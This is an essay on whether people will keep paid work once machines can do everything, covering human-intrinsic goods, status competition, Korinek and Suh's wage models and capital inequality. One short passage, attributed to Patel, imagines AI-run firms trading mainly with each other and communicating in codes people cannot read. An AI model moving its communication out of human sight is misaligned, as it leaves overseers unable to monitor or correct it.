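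Moral beliefs affect employment mainly through the law, since people don't choose a judge the way they choose a product. Other legal rules protect jobs without any moral purpose. In the interview with Patel, Imas mentioned the licences that lawyers need, and the client's need for somebody who is accountable for the work and can be fired. Both would keep people employed even if machines did the work better and clients didn't care who did it. Regulation can also delay the use of machines. A data scientist at a medical charity told Lichtenberg that he used ChatGPT to build a prototype calculator of cancer patients' chances of survival in about a month, and that legal review, grant applications and other paperwork then held it up for years.

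These rules may protect fewer jobs than they appear to. If the law requires a lawyer's signature but machines do the drafting, one lawyer can sign as many documents as fifty used to write, unless the law also sets how much time she must spend on each.

Trammell told Patel that all such barriers are transitional, including laws that reserve the jobs of judge, juror and legislator for people. He pointed out that political systems have changed many times, from bands of hunter-gatherers to empires, and argued that a much more efficient system run by AI would tend to outcompete the others. He may be right over centuries, but the rules could still last through a young lawyer's career. He also assumes that countries that keep the rules will lose enough by doing so that they either abandon them or are overtaken.

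### Why a person is not like a horse

The other explanations for why employers hire people all compare people with machines at some task. But if customers are paying for a person to do the work, it doesn't matter how well a machine could do it. The host of a podcast by the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the research organisation where Ozimek works, described this as work that AI "cannot do, by definition".

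Restrepo's ceiling on wages no longer applies either. If customers won't accept any amount of compute as a replacement for a person, her pay can keep rising as they get richer.

The argument holds only if customers value the result less when a machine replaces the person, in enough jobs and by a large enough margin to employ a large workforce. Imas told Patel that it works only if people differ from horses in this respect. Farmers didn't care what pulled the plough as long as the field was ploughed, so they replaced horses with tractors.

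Buyers also need to know who made what they are buying. In 2008 a painting that had sold for $2 million as a Picasso turned out to be a forgery. Its owner was unhappy even though the painting looked the same, and Ozimek cites the case to show how much buyers may care about who made a thing. The case also shows how easily a seller can deceive a buyer. As machines get better at imitating people, customers will depend more on someone to verify that a person did the work. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to emerge.

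### Trammell's example

A mild taste for human services can be enough to give workers most of the income in a very rich economy. Trammell shows this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), where he supposes that each person consumes an amount K of goods made by machines and an amount L of services provided by people, and that their wellbeing is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

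Machine-made goods never add more than 10 to a person's wellbeing, however many the person has, and human services never add more than 1. People could live well without any human services. The first unit of machine-made goods is also worth ten times as much as the first unit of human services.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit adds to wellbeing. This is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives spending, so

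labour share = L·e^−L ÷ (L·e^−L + 10K·e^−K).

Since there is a limited number of people, suppose that L stays at 1 while machines make more and more:

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Machine-made goods that one unit of human services buys | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

When K doubles from 5 to 10, the price of machine-made goods relative to human services falls to less than a hundredth of what it was. People buy twice as many machine-made goods but spend far less on them. At K = 10, human services provide only about 6 per cent of people's wellbeing but take nearly all their spending, because one more unit of machine-made goods is worth almost nothing to them.

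Labour's share is lowest when K is 1. When K is smaller, the share is higher because there are too few machine-made goods to take much of the spending. In an economy like this one, labour's share could fall for a long time before it started to rise, and observers could not predict from the fall where the share would end up.

The result also holds for numbers other than 10 and for other formulas, as long as there is an upper limit to the wellbeing that machine-made goods can provide. With such a limit, the value of an additional unit eventually falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles. If it fell by exactly half, spending on these goods would stay constant, and if it fell by less than half, labour's share would shrink.

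Human services are also a luxury in this example. If the average budget is 1 and K is 5, people with budgets below 0.38 buy only machine-made goods. People with larger budgets also buy human services, and the share of their budget they spend on these services rises towards about five-sixths as they get richer.

Trammell does not expect the economy to follow this path. He thinks inventors will keep finding new things for machines to make, which raises the upper limit, and that people will have less and less time for human services as the alternatives improve. His example still shows that near-total automation does not by itself imply a labour share of zero.

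### What standard growth models leave out

Most economic models of automation imply that labour's share of income falls to zero. Trammell traces this to two simplifications. Standard models combine everything the economy produces into one quantity, output. They also assume that each unit of output can become either one unit of consumption or one unit of new machines. Labour can then remain valuable only if a shortage of it would limit the production of everything, including machines. It is hard to see why robots that can do any physical or mental task would need people to build more robots. If they did, robots would stay scarce, and human services would not become so valuable relative to them.

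Trammell separates the two kinds of production:

C = u((1−s)K, L) and next year's K = K + sAK − δK.

Here K is the stock of machines, s is the fraction of them that build other machines, A is the number each of those builds in a year, and δ is the fraction that wear out each year. No human work goes into making machines, but people still enjoy human services as consumers. Suppose half the machines build others at a rate of one a year and a tenth wear out each year. The stock grows by 40 per cent a year and increases tenfold in about seven years. If the machine-made goods in the table grew as fast, from 1 to 10, labour's share would rise from 9 to 99 per cent over those seven years.

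The assumption of a constant price is already wrong, because machines and equipment have become cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades.

Standard models also assume that everybody, rich or poor, divides their budget between goods in the same proportions. Economists assume this because it lets them add up different people's purchases into a single measure of consumption. But the assumption rules out luxuries, and so the possibility that people spend a larger share of their money on human services as they get richer.

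### From spending to the labour share

If machines make everything else, labour's share of income equals the share that people spend on human-intrinsic goods. For example, if total income is £1,000 and people spend £300 of it on these goods, labour receives 30 per cent, no matter how many machines there are or how good they are.

Spending on human services adds to labour's share only if the money reaches the people who provide them. Americans spend 1.1 per cent of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation, but wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 per cent, since some of the price of a concert ticket pays for the hall. Savings add nothing to labour's share if machines build whatever the savings pay for. People who save half their income and spend 60 per cent of the rest on human services spend only 30 per cent of their income on them. Work that the law reserves for people also adds to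 labour's share, as does work that people still do in competition with machines, although in Restrepo's model the part from competing work shrinks towards zero.

The rule also implies that workers' wages depend on machine owners wanting human services. Patel pointed out that people who work for one another will still buy some machine-made goods, so part of their money stops circulating among them, and machines do not buy human services in return. In the £1,000 economy, suppose that some people own all the machines and the others live on wages. If both groups spend 30 per cent of their income on human services, wages are £300, of which £210 comes from the owners. If the owners spend only 10 per cent of their income on human services, wages fall to £125, because the workers also have less to spend on each other. If the owners spend nothing on them, wages fall to zero, however much workers value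 each other's services.

Ozimek's redistribution would therefore create work as well as income. If wages are £125, moving £200 from the owners to the workers would raise wages to £175, because the workers would spend more of the money on human services than the owners would.

Even a high labour share would not guarantee most workers a good income. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could receive most of the income from labour. A nurse can care for only a few patients at once, but a singer can reach millions through recordings, so how widely that income is shared depends largely on whether people spend their money on care and teaching or on top entertainers.

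## The view that competition for status keeps people working

A rich man who hires a pianist for his party may love the music, but he may also want his guests to notice that he can afford a pianist when other hosts only play recordings. If people buy human work to outdo one another, the owners of machines might spend heavily on it even if they don't enjoy it much. Competition for status also gives everyone else a reason to keep earning once they are comfortable.

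### Needs that rise with everyone else's

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week covered only absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have. He wrote in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that relative needs might never be satisfied, since "the higher the general level, the higher still are they". The forecast therefore depended on a change in morals, in which people would stop admiring the rich. Keynes predicted that once society no longer attached much importance to wealth, people would see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some would go on chasing it, but nobody else would feel obliged to applaud.

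The American economist Thorstein Veblen had already given reasons to doubt that they would. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) he argued that each class copies the spending of the class above it. City dwellers show their wealth by buying things because strangers cannot see how much free time they have. In surveys in Sweden and the United States, people cared much more about how their income compared with other people's than about how their leisure did, which fits this account.

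In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that growth cannot make more plentiful, such as the house with the best view in town. As ordinary goods get cheaper, people have more money to bid against one another for positional goods. Factories could make other status goods, such as designer handbags, in any number, but these lose some of their appeal when everybody has one.

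Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, describes an expenditure cascade, in which the richest households spend more on houses and luxuries, those just below them spend more to keep up, and the pressure reaches families whose own incomes have not risen. In *Trickle-down consumption* (Bangor Daily News, 2013), he explains that people's standards "tend to be local", so they compare themselves mostly with those around them. People can feel this pressure without being vain, since parents who want a place at the best state school may have to outbid other parents for a house nearby.

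### Two households and two cars

Suppose two households on the same street each work 40 hours a week and drive similar cars. Either could work five more hours and spend the pay on a smarter car. Having the smarter car is worth 10 points to a household, having the shabbier one costs it 10, and losing five hours of free time costs 4. Assume that a smarter car is no nicer to drive. One household's score then depends on what both do:

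| | Neighbours work 40 hours | Neighbours work 45 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Household works 40 hours | 0 | −10 |
| Household works 45 hours | 6 | −4 |

Whatever the neighbours do, the household scores more by working 45 hours than 40. The neighbours reason the same way, so both work longer, their cars match again, and each household is 4 points worse off than before. In reality, more expensive cars are also nicer, so households get something for the extra work, though possibly less than the lost time is worth to them.

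Competition for status may explain why people want to work, but it doesn't by itself explain why employers hire them. When people compete by buying cars, for example, their spending creates jobs as long as people build the cars, but not once machines build them from start to finish.

Status creates its own demand for labour only when human time is what people show off, as when they employ a chauffeur. In Veblen's account, rich households kept servants with little to do because the servants' idleness showed how much labour the master could afford to waste.

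### Inequality and working hours

Most of the evidence is about labour supply. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, turned Veblen's idea into a model in which a worker enjoys only what she consumes beyond a fraction v of what some richer group consumes. If she earns one unit an hour, and δ measures how much she dislikes work, she chooses

hours = 1/δ + v × (consumption of the richer group).

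Suppose she would work 30 hours a week if she compared herself with nobody, and v is 0.1. If the rich consume 120 units a week, she works 42 hours, and if they consume 150, she works 45, although her wage is the same.

Bowles and Park tested the prediction using annual working hours in ten rich countries from 1963 to 1998. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for income, wages, unemployment, union membership and women's share of employment. Their main measure of inequality was the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to median pay. When it was one standard deviation higher, people worked 3.4 per cent longer. Two other measures gave 2.2 and 1.8 per cent. These differences come to between 30 and 60 hours in a 1,700-hour working year. If the main estimate is taken literally, inequality accounts for 59 per cent of the 1992 gap in hours between the United States and Sweden.

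The income effect in the same equation is large by comparison. Doubling output per head is associated with about 15 per cent fewer hours, so seven years of 2 per cent growth would cancel the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in inequality.

Linda Bell and Richard Freeman instead argue that people work longer where pay is unequal because promotion is worth more there. Bowles and Park reply that hours also rise with pay gaps between industries, and a worker can't win a promotion in another industry by impressing her own boss. They also cite Park's finding that employment among American wives was higher where men's pay was more unequal. They concede that both explanations probably hold and may be impossible to tell apart.

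Their results are less robust than they suggest. When they used a separate series for manufacturing workers, the main coefficient fell by half. When they used the pay gaps between industries and split the period at 1983, the effect in each part was smaller than over the whole period and only marginally significant.

CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a textbook chapter, plots data from later research by Oh, Park and Bowles on ten countries between 1900 and 2000. People generally worked longer hours where and when the richest 1 per cent received a larger share of income. However, trade unions and labour parties grew stronger over much of that century, which could have reduced both working hours and the share going to the richest.

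Veblen expected people to display their wealth more through spending and less through leisure. Working hours still fell a long way, so competition for status may have slowed the decline but did not stop it.

If the extra work benefits nobody, a tax on spending could raise total wellbeing. Bowles and Park argue for a higher rate on the rich, because their spending sets the standard for the most people. They mention the village of Mamaroneck, New York, which limited house sizes for this reason.

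### When the neighbours get richer

Comparing countries can't settle the matter because they differ in too many ways, so other researchers have studied neighbours. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) used the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which picks a postcode at random each week and gives cash and a new BMW to the participants who live there. Because chance decides whose neighbours get richer, it is fair to compare people whose neighbours won with people whose neighbours didn't.

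In the working-paper version, which the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, having a winner next door made a household almost 7 percentage points more likely to buy a car within six months, and the household's main car was on average half a year newer. Most people who won a BMW no longer had one six months later, so they do not seem to have been eager to show it off.

The neighbours may not have been envious either. *Interpersonal Effects in Consumption* examines car purchases by all the residents of two Finnish provinces over several years. These residents also followed their neighbours' purchases, especially recent ones and those of the nearest neighbours, but most of the evidence suggested that neighbours were passing on information about cars, which could also explain the lottery result.

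Envy better explains the findings of Bertrand and Morse's *Trickle-Down Consumption* (2016). Households that are not rich spend a larger share of their income when the people at the top earn and consume more. Rising local prices, growing wealth and expectations of higher income could not fully account for this, and the households shifted their budgets towards goods and services that other people can see. These findings fit Frank's cascade well, but a household can spend a larger share of its income by saving less, without working longer hours.

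Van Rooij, Coibion and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of comparison most directly in *Keeping Up with the Jansens*. They told randomly chosen Dutch households the average income or debt of people like them, which changed what the households believed about their peers. Some evidence suggested that people rearranged their purchases to keep up, but the effect on spending over the following months was small. Comparisons with peers also influenced decisions about work and whether people later had jobs.

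*Keeping Up with the Jansens* reports that people who came to believe they earned more than their peers became much happier and also more opposed to redistribution. That opposition would matter if most people came to depend on redistribution.

*Relative Income Concerns and the Rise in Married Women's Employment* (1998), by the economists Neumark and Postlewaite, finds evidence that American women were more likely to have a job if their sister's husband earned more than their own. In Germany, people who compare their pay more intensely with that of others in the same occupation work more overtime, according to *Keeping up with the Joneses*. But ambitious people may both compare their pay more and work more overtime, so the comparison may not cause the overtime.

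Competition for status probably leads some people to work longer, but the studies that measure this most cleanly find more effect on what people buy or how happy they are than on how many hours they work.

### If every good were free

Some defenders of the status view argue that competition for status would also keep employers hiring. They imagine a machine that can make any good and most services at no cost. While only some people have one, the goods it makes become cheap and everything else becomes relatively more expensive, as in Baumol's account. Once everybody has one, the prices of those goods fall to zero. Designer shoes then no longer impress the neighbours, whose machine can make the same pair.

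If people still want to outrank one another, they must do it with something scarce. Human time would still be scarce, so they would show off things that took up other people's time, such as a hand-stitched shirt or a private tutor. Hand embroidery is already a luxury, even though machines can embroider initials more cheaply, and some shirtmakers offer to put initials on machine-made shirts so that they look handmade.

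Workers would have no use for wages that bought only free goods, so they would work in return for other people's time. Suppose ten people value one another's time equally and each works 20 hours a week for the rest. Each can then buy 20 hours of service, and anyone who wants to show off 30 has to work 30. If they all do, nobody gains status over the others. The rivalry between the two households earlier had the same result, but here rivalry creates the jobs as well as the wish to work.

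Defenders of the argument accept that incomes would be unequal, because some people's time would be in greater demand. They also concede that the argument fails if the machines can copy people, since human time would no longer be scarce. The argument also depends heavily on everyone owning a machine. If a few people owned them all, everyone else's pay would depend on the owners' tastes, as in the £1,000 economy described earlier.

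### Paying for what others cannot have

People may want exclusive things even when nobody is watching. Imas and the economist Kristof Madarász built a model in which the more other people want a good and cannot have it, the more a person wants it. They drew on the French thinker René Girard, who held that people want things partly because others want them.

When Imas and Madarász told participants in their experiments that a random group would have no chance to get a product, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product. Participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone, and the exclusion was random, so it gave no clue to the product's quality. When the researchers measured whole demand curves, the median price people would pay again nearly doubled as exclusion became more likely. Imas concludes that such desires are hard to satiate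 because they depend on comparison with others.

The experiments are good evidence that people want things others can't have, but weaker evidence that this desire will keep anyone employed. Imas and Madarász made the product exclusive by keeping some people from having it. A company could do the same with a machine-made vase by producing a hundred copies and deleting the design.

The desire to have what others can't helps workers only if buyers more readily believe that human work is exclusive than that machine work is. A later experiment with art prints by Imas and Graelin Mandel suggests they do. Even so, this desire applies more to commissioned portraits than to nursing, because patients don't want nursing any less when others can have it too. Someone who pays double for one exclusive thing also has less to spend on the next.

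### Beaches, lawsuits and fortunes

The thought experiment treats human time as almost the only scarce thing left. In the Forethought essay, Trammell replies that much else would be scarce too, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. Homes close to the centre of a city are also limited in number. A villa on an unspoiled beach displays wealth at least as well as a butler does, and the money goes to whoever owned the beach. Trammell notes that mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation together.

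Trammell also points to contest goods, such as legal services, marketing, cybersecurity and weapons, whose value depends on how much of them a buyer has compared with others. Suppose two companies dispute £1 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work on the case. Each does best to spend £250,000, whatever the price of legal work. If machines make that work a hundred times cheaper, each company buys a hundred times as much and still has an even chance. The companies compete and spend as much as before, but if machines do all the work, lawyers earn nothing from it.

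Trammell expects spending on lawsuits to take a shrinking share of income if the evidence decides a case once both sides have done enough work. But in a war that the larger force is almost certain to win, each side has reason to keep adding machines, so military spending could take an ever larger share. Labour's share of income would then fall towards zero, even if people still enjoyed hiring one another.

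He also expects the rich to change how they compete. They can win status by keeping a useless entourage or by owning a productive asset that impresses others, such as a racehorse, a newspaper or a rocket company. Some may want to be richer than their rivals. People who compete through productive assets or wealth keep their money invested, so they own a growing share of the world's wealth.

Suppose two heirs have £1 billion each and earn 10 per cent a year. One spends 3 per cent of her fortune every year on staff and performers, and the other reinvests everything. After fifty years the first has about £29 billion and the second £117 billion. Spending on people has risen 29-fold but fallen from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent of their combined wealth. The staff could be far better paid while labour's share of income shrinks. Trammell says that in principle two people competing over the size of their fortunes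 could push labour's share to zero, provided machines no longer need labour to build more machines.

For that to happen, the taste for investment has to last and governments have to leave the fortunes alone. The second heir's children might prefer to spend money on an entourage rather than invest it. Some assets that confer status also employ people whom machines may not replace. A football club is worth owning partly because its players are human, so owners who compete through clubs would still bid up the players' pay.

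### Wanting work without being hired

Near-total automation would not necessarily weaken people's wish to keep up with others. In the example from Bowles and Park's model, the worker would want to work 170 hours a week if the owners of machines consumed 1,400 units a week, but a week has only 168 hours. Frank's remark about local standards suggests that she would probably stop comparing herself with the owners long before that and compete with people more like herself.

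However, her wish for longer hours doesn't create a job. If machines can build the cars that the two households compete over, each household that offers five more hours only adds to the supply of labour. Where jobs are scarce, that pushes pay down, as Meade feared. The labour-supply effect can therefore survive automation in full while people still end up without work or face more competition for the work that is left.

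Competition for status can also sustain demand for labour after near-total automation, because employing a human butler can confer status that a machine doing the same job perfectly does not. This lasts only while rich people prefer to show off by buying other people's time rather than through beaches, lawsuits or the size of their fortunes, and only while that time is scarce enough to impress. If they stop doing so, millions of people may still want to earn more than their neighbours but find nobody to pay them. They would have to compete in ways that need no employer, as amateur athletes and schoolchildren already do.

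## The view that machines will earn almost all income

Even if people keep hiring one another for companionship or status, they may spend very little on it compared with what the owners of machines earn. This is the outcome in most economic models of automation.

### When machines outnumber people

In the Forethought essay, Trammell compares workers to Italians. The rest of the world earns far more than Italy, mainly because it has many more people. If machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, the machines' owners will receive most of the world's income for the same reason.

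The simplest version treats machines and people as perfect substitutes. Count machines in units that each do one person's work. Then K machines and L workers produce Y = A(K + L), where A is what one machine or one worker produces. Competition pays each of them A, so workers receive AL out of a total of A(K + L), and

labour share = L/(L + K).

With one machine per worker, workers' share of income is 50 per cent. With nine it is 10 per cent, and with 99 it is 1 per cent. If the number of machines per worker doubled every two years, the fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would take about thirteen years. The wage stays at A throughout. Restrepo's long-run result has the same form, with compute in place of machines.

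### How wages rise and then collapse

The formula describes the end of the process. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how the economy gets there. It ranks tasks by complexity, interpreted as the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do every task below a complexity frontier that rises exponentially. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, as in the weak-link models.

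While the frontier is low, people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, and they earn more than machines. Each advance of the frontier raises output, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people used to do, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Once machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, too few human-only tasks remain to employ everyone. Some people then have to do the same tasks as machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns.

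In one of Korinek and Suh's examples there are ten machines per worker, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. Their equations give these results, with the wage before any automation set at one:

| Tasks machines can do | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 6.7 | 78% |
| 88% | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 9% |

An economist watching the wage rise nearly sevenfold would have little warning that it was about to fall. It then loses 85 per cent of its value as the share of tasks done by machines grows from 83 to 91 per cent. Automating the last 9 per cent has no further effect on the wage.

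More machines would postpone the collapse in wages. With 100 machines per worker, it would not be complete until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how quickly automation reduces the tasks left to humans, compared with how quickly investment makes human work scarce relative to machines.

### Four simulated paths

The brain has finite computing power, so there may be a limit to how complex a task people can do. If there is, automation eventually passes it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, people always have some tasks left, and wages can rise forever if enough remain.

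Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, all starting with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and labour receiving 66 per cent of income:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise almost in step.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. Output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year.
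- **Full automation in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years, and fast growth starts sooner.
- **A burst of automation with a long tail.** Machines quickly take over a large part of all work but never finish. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has made people scarce again.

The 20-year and five-year cases follow the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, the wage in both cases ends nearly two-thirds below its starting level.

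When complexity has no limit, the speed of automation decides the outcome. The same parameters imply the following long-run results:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth of wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 6% | falls to zero |
| 20% | none, after a collapse | falls to zero |

At 15 per cent a year, wages double about every twelve years, but output grows by 18 per cent a year, so labour's share falls towards zero. (The March 2024 draft says that labour's share goes to one in this case, which must be a slip, since wages grow more slowly than output.) The growth rates are too high to be forecasts, partly because households in this calibration end up saving 56 per cent of output.

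Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If machines also do research, productivity, A, grows, and wages recover after the collapse and rise ever faster. If production needs something nobody can make more of, such as minerals, each added machine contributes less and less. With minerals taking 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but do not model them together.

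They also consider a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it would not intervene until year 14, when it would start to slow automation. Wages would keep rising, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all the output it could have had.

### Why Piketty may be right about the future

A fall in labour's share of income matters partly because people own machines far less equally than they own their labour. In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all work.

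In the past, capital (machines, buildings and other productive property) needed workers. Each worker could use only so many tools, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own the wells in a desert. If they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls, and everyone else benefits. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour in the United States. They add that if it did, growth would have accelerated over the past few centuries, because machines could have multiplied without needing more workers.

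Robots that can work without people would remove this correction. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and many others own little except part of a house, which would not contribute to building robots. If all income came from capital, and everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

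Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, because the rich will probably save more and earn higher returns. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, already hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment for workers who have too little of it. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, could stop this.

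### Albrecht's objections

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that labour's share of income may fall a long way but doubts that it will approach zero. He argues that this would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew without limit relative to labour.

He is too pessimistic in saying that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In the formula Y = A(K + L), a worker still produces and earns A, and labour's share stays well above zero unless the number of machines keeps growing. Both of his routes to machines earning almost all income therefore depend on people adding machines for ever.

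Machines will earn almost all income only if each additional machine earns enough to make up for its loss of value and to reward savers for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Machines lose value quickly when progress is fast, because next year's model makes this year's obsolete, and he thinks a loss of 30 per cent a year is plausible for advanced AI hardware. A machine would then have to return about 33 per cent a year, no matter how many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, the stock of machines would stop growing, perhaps with capital taking 70 or 80 per cent of income.

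Korinek and Suh assume that a machine produces half its own value each year and loses 10 per cent of it, which is more than enough for accumulation to continue. With Albrecht's figures it would still continue, though growth would drop from 18 to about 8.5 per cent a year. If, with those figures, a machine produced only 30 per cent of its value each year, accumulation would end. Nobody knows what fully automated factories would return. Rapid obsolescence also suggests that machines are becoming cheaper to build, which makes it easier for accumulation to continue.

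Albrecht also objects that the tax on capital would lower wages. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to the tax by saving less until the return before tax has risen to compensate. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. International coordination would not prevent this, since people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it. This is a strong objection as long as wages depend on how many machines there are. Under perfect substitution, the wage is A however many machines there are, so the tax could pay for transfers to workers without lowering their pay. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth, by more than a capital tax does today, but think it worthwhile.

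### The time it takes to enjoy human work

All these models leave out human-intrinsic goods, which people value because humans provide them. In Trammell's utility example, a mild taste for such goods could give labour almost all income, but he expects these tastes to slow the decline in labour's share, not reverse it.

One of his reasons is that people have only 24 hours in a day. When workers make shirts or process insurance claims, their customers give up no time to benefit. If people are valuable only for the human touch, the customer has to be there to enjoy it, and an hour at a concert is an hour away from everything else. The essay expresses this by changing the formula for wellbeing to

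u = (1 − L)·N(1 − e^(−K)) + L.

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human services, K is the quantity of machine-made goods and N is their quality. A person who moves all their time to human services gains 1 and loses N(1 − e^(−K)), so nobody wants human services once N(1 − e^(−K)) is above 1. If N is 0.9, this never happens, however many goods there are. If N is 2, it happens once K passes about 0.7. In the earlier example, more machine-made goods made human services more valuable by comparison, but here, if N is above 1, enough of them make human services not worth having even for free.

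Trammell says that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber, and that the rich ones among them would not take the Uber even if it were free. Limited appetite, stamina and space at home have a similar effect, since eating a meal cooked by a person means forgoing a better one cooked by a machine.

The formula exaggerates, because under it people spend either all their time on human services or none. Most people like variety, and someone with superb machine-made entertainment might still want a human concert once a month. The argument is also weaker where people can do a small part of the work without taking up the customer's time, though Trammell doubts that buyers would pay much for a machine-made sweater with a single human stitch. He also notes that some human services involve a lot of labour but take little of the customer's time, as when a musician performs a piece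 she spent years writing.

A reader of the essay objected that hardly anyone would choose a future as the only human being. That is surely true, but people can spend time with friends and family without paying them, so wanting human company doesn't necessarily create paid work.

### Savers who never have enough

Trammell's utility example also assumed that everyone reaches satiation in machine-made goods. Some people may not. He gives the case of a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, at a time when engineers can build happy artificial minds. If one unit of capital makes one such mind, which she values at α, her wellbeing is

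αpK + 10(1 − e^(−(1−p)K)) + 1 − e^(−L),

where p is the fraction of her capital that she devotes to making minds. Another unit of capital is never worth less than α to her, however rich she is.

If everyone were like her and α were 0.1, ten units of machine-made goods per person would leave labour with 27 per cent of income, instead of the 99 per cent in the original example. A hundred units would leave it with less than 4 per cent. Other people might always want more capital, to live longer, expand their minds or spread a religion or political cause.

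Even if only a few people still want more capital when others have had enough, they save more and so come to own most of the wealth, as the second of the two heirs did. Labour's share of all income then approaches the share of their income that these savers spend on human work, which may be close to zero. Trammell says that in principle a single such saver would be enough. Patel thinks such people already exist. He observes that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta, which spends its money on data centres.

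Imas replied that this depends on the return to capital. If people have enough of what machines make, building more machines will earn less, and the rich will have less reason to invest and more reason to spend. Over the past two centuries, he said, people grew much richer and invested more, but they also consumed more, which kept others employed. Industrialists usually accumulated wealth to win admiration, and they eventually spent it on things like libraries.

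Patel answered that past investment also employed people, because workers had to build whatever the money paid for. If robots build everything, only consumption can create work. He also doubted that returns would be low in a fast-growing economy. Trammell thought they could be, depending on how one measures them. If one robot can turn itself into a hundred in a year, but the price of a concert also rises from one robot to a hundred, someone who wants concerts gains nothing by waiting. This supports Imas's argument for ordinary savers. Someone who wants the robots for their own sake still gains a hundredfold, and Imas conceded that he had no answer if a few such people came to own most of the wealth.

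In the past, the fortunes of the rich did not last. Their owners died, and heirs squandered the money or foundations gave it away. Trammell and Patel think that trusts, AI investment managers and perhaps much longer lives could keep future fortunes intact.

### A machine economy that buys nothing from people

The owners in these arguments are still people with some human tastes. Patel also imagines an economy in which machines build factories, do research and trade mostly with one another. Since these machines buy no human services, the human economy could grow while its share of the total keeps shrinking.

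According to the argument from comparative advantage, machines might still hire people if that saved compute. Patel thinks working with people would cost too much, because firms would organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in codes people can't read. In the earlier example, a person could earn up to 20 units an hour by writing letters, but no firm would hire her if waiting for her and checking her work cost 25. Trammell added that a firm today may keep a person for a whole job because a machine would do nine-tenths of it badly. In the same way, a future firm may refuse to give a person even a tenth of the job, because she would lower the quality or speed of the rest.

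Patel also expects competition to favour firms and AI systems that reinvest everything, which may leave little demand for human services. Imas saw no reason why a fully autonomous AI would prefer dealing with people. He suggested that evolution might strengthen this preference in humans, since those who want human company are more likely to find partners and have children. Trammell doubted that this would matter if the people who accumulate capital can live for ever.

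How much of this counts towards labour's share depends partly on accounting. National income includes what people consume and what they invest. Trammell pointed out that a self-replicating machine that nobody owns might not appear in the figures. Labour's share, as currently measured, could then stay high while people controlled only a very small part of the world's resources.

### High wages, low shares and a few stars

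A labour share near zero does not imply low pay. Forethought's essay is about the share. Trammell thinks the most straightforward models imply that wages rise once machines can do everything, because people gain from trading with machines, just as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But he thinks wages could also fall to zero, for example if customers no longer have time for human services.

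He worries about labour's share mainly because of what it implies for inheritance and influence over the future. A share that settled at 3 per cent would have much the same consequences as one that fell to zero, and so would a larger share that went mostly to a handful of entertainers. If labour received 10 per cent of all income and the top 0.1 per cent of workers took nine-tenths of it, all other workers would share 1 per cent of the economy's income.

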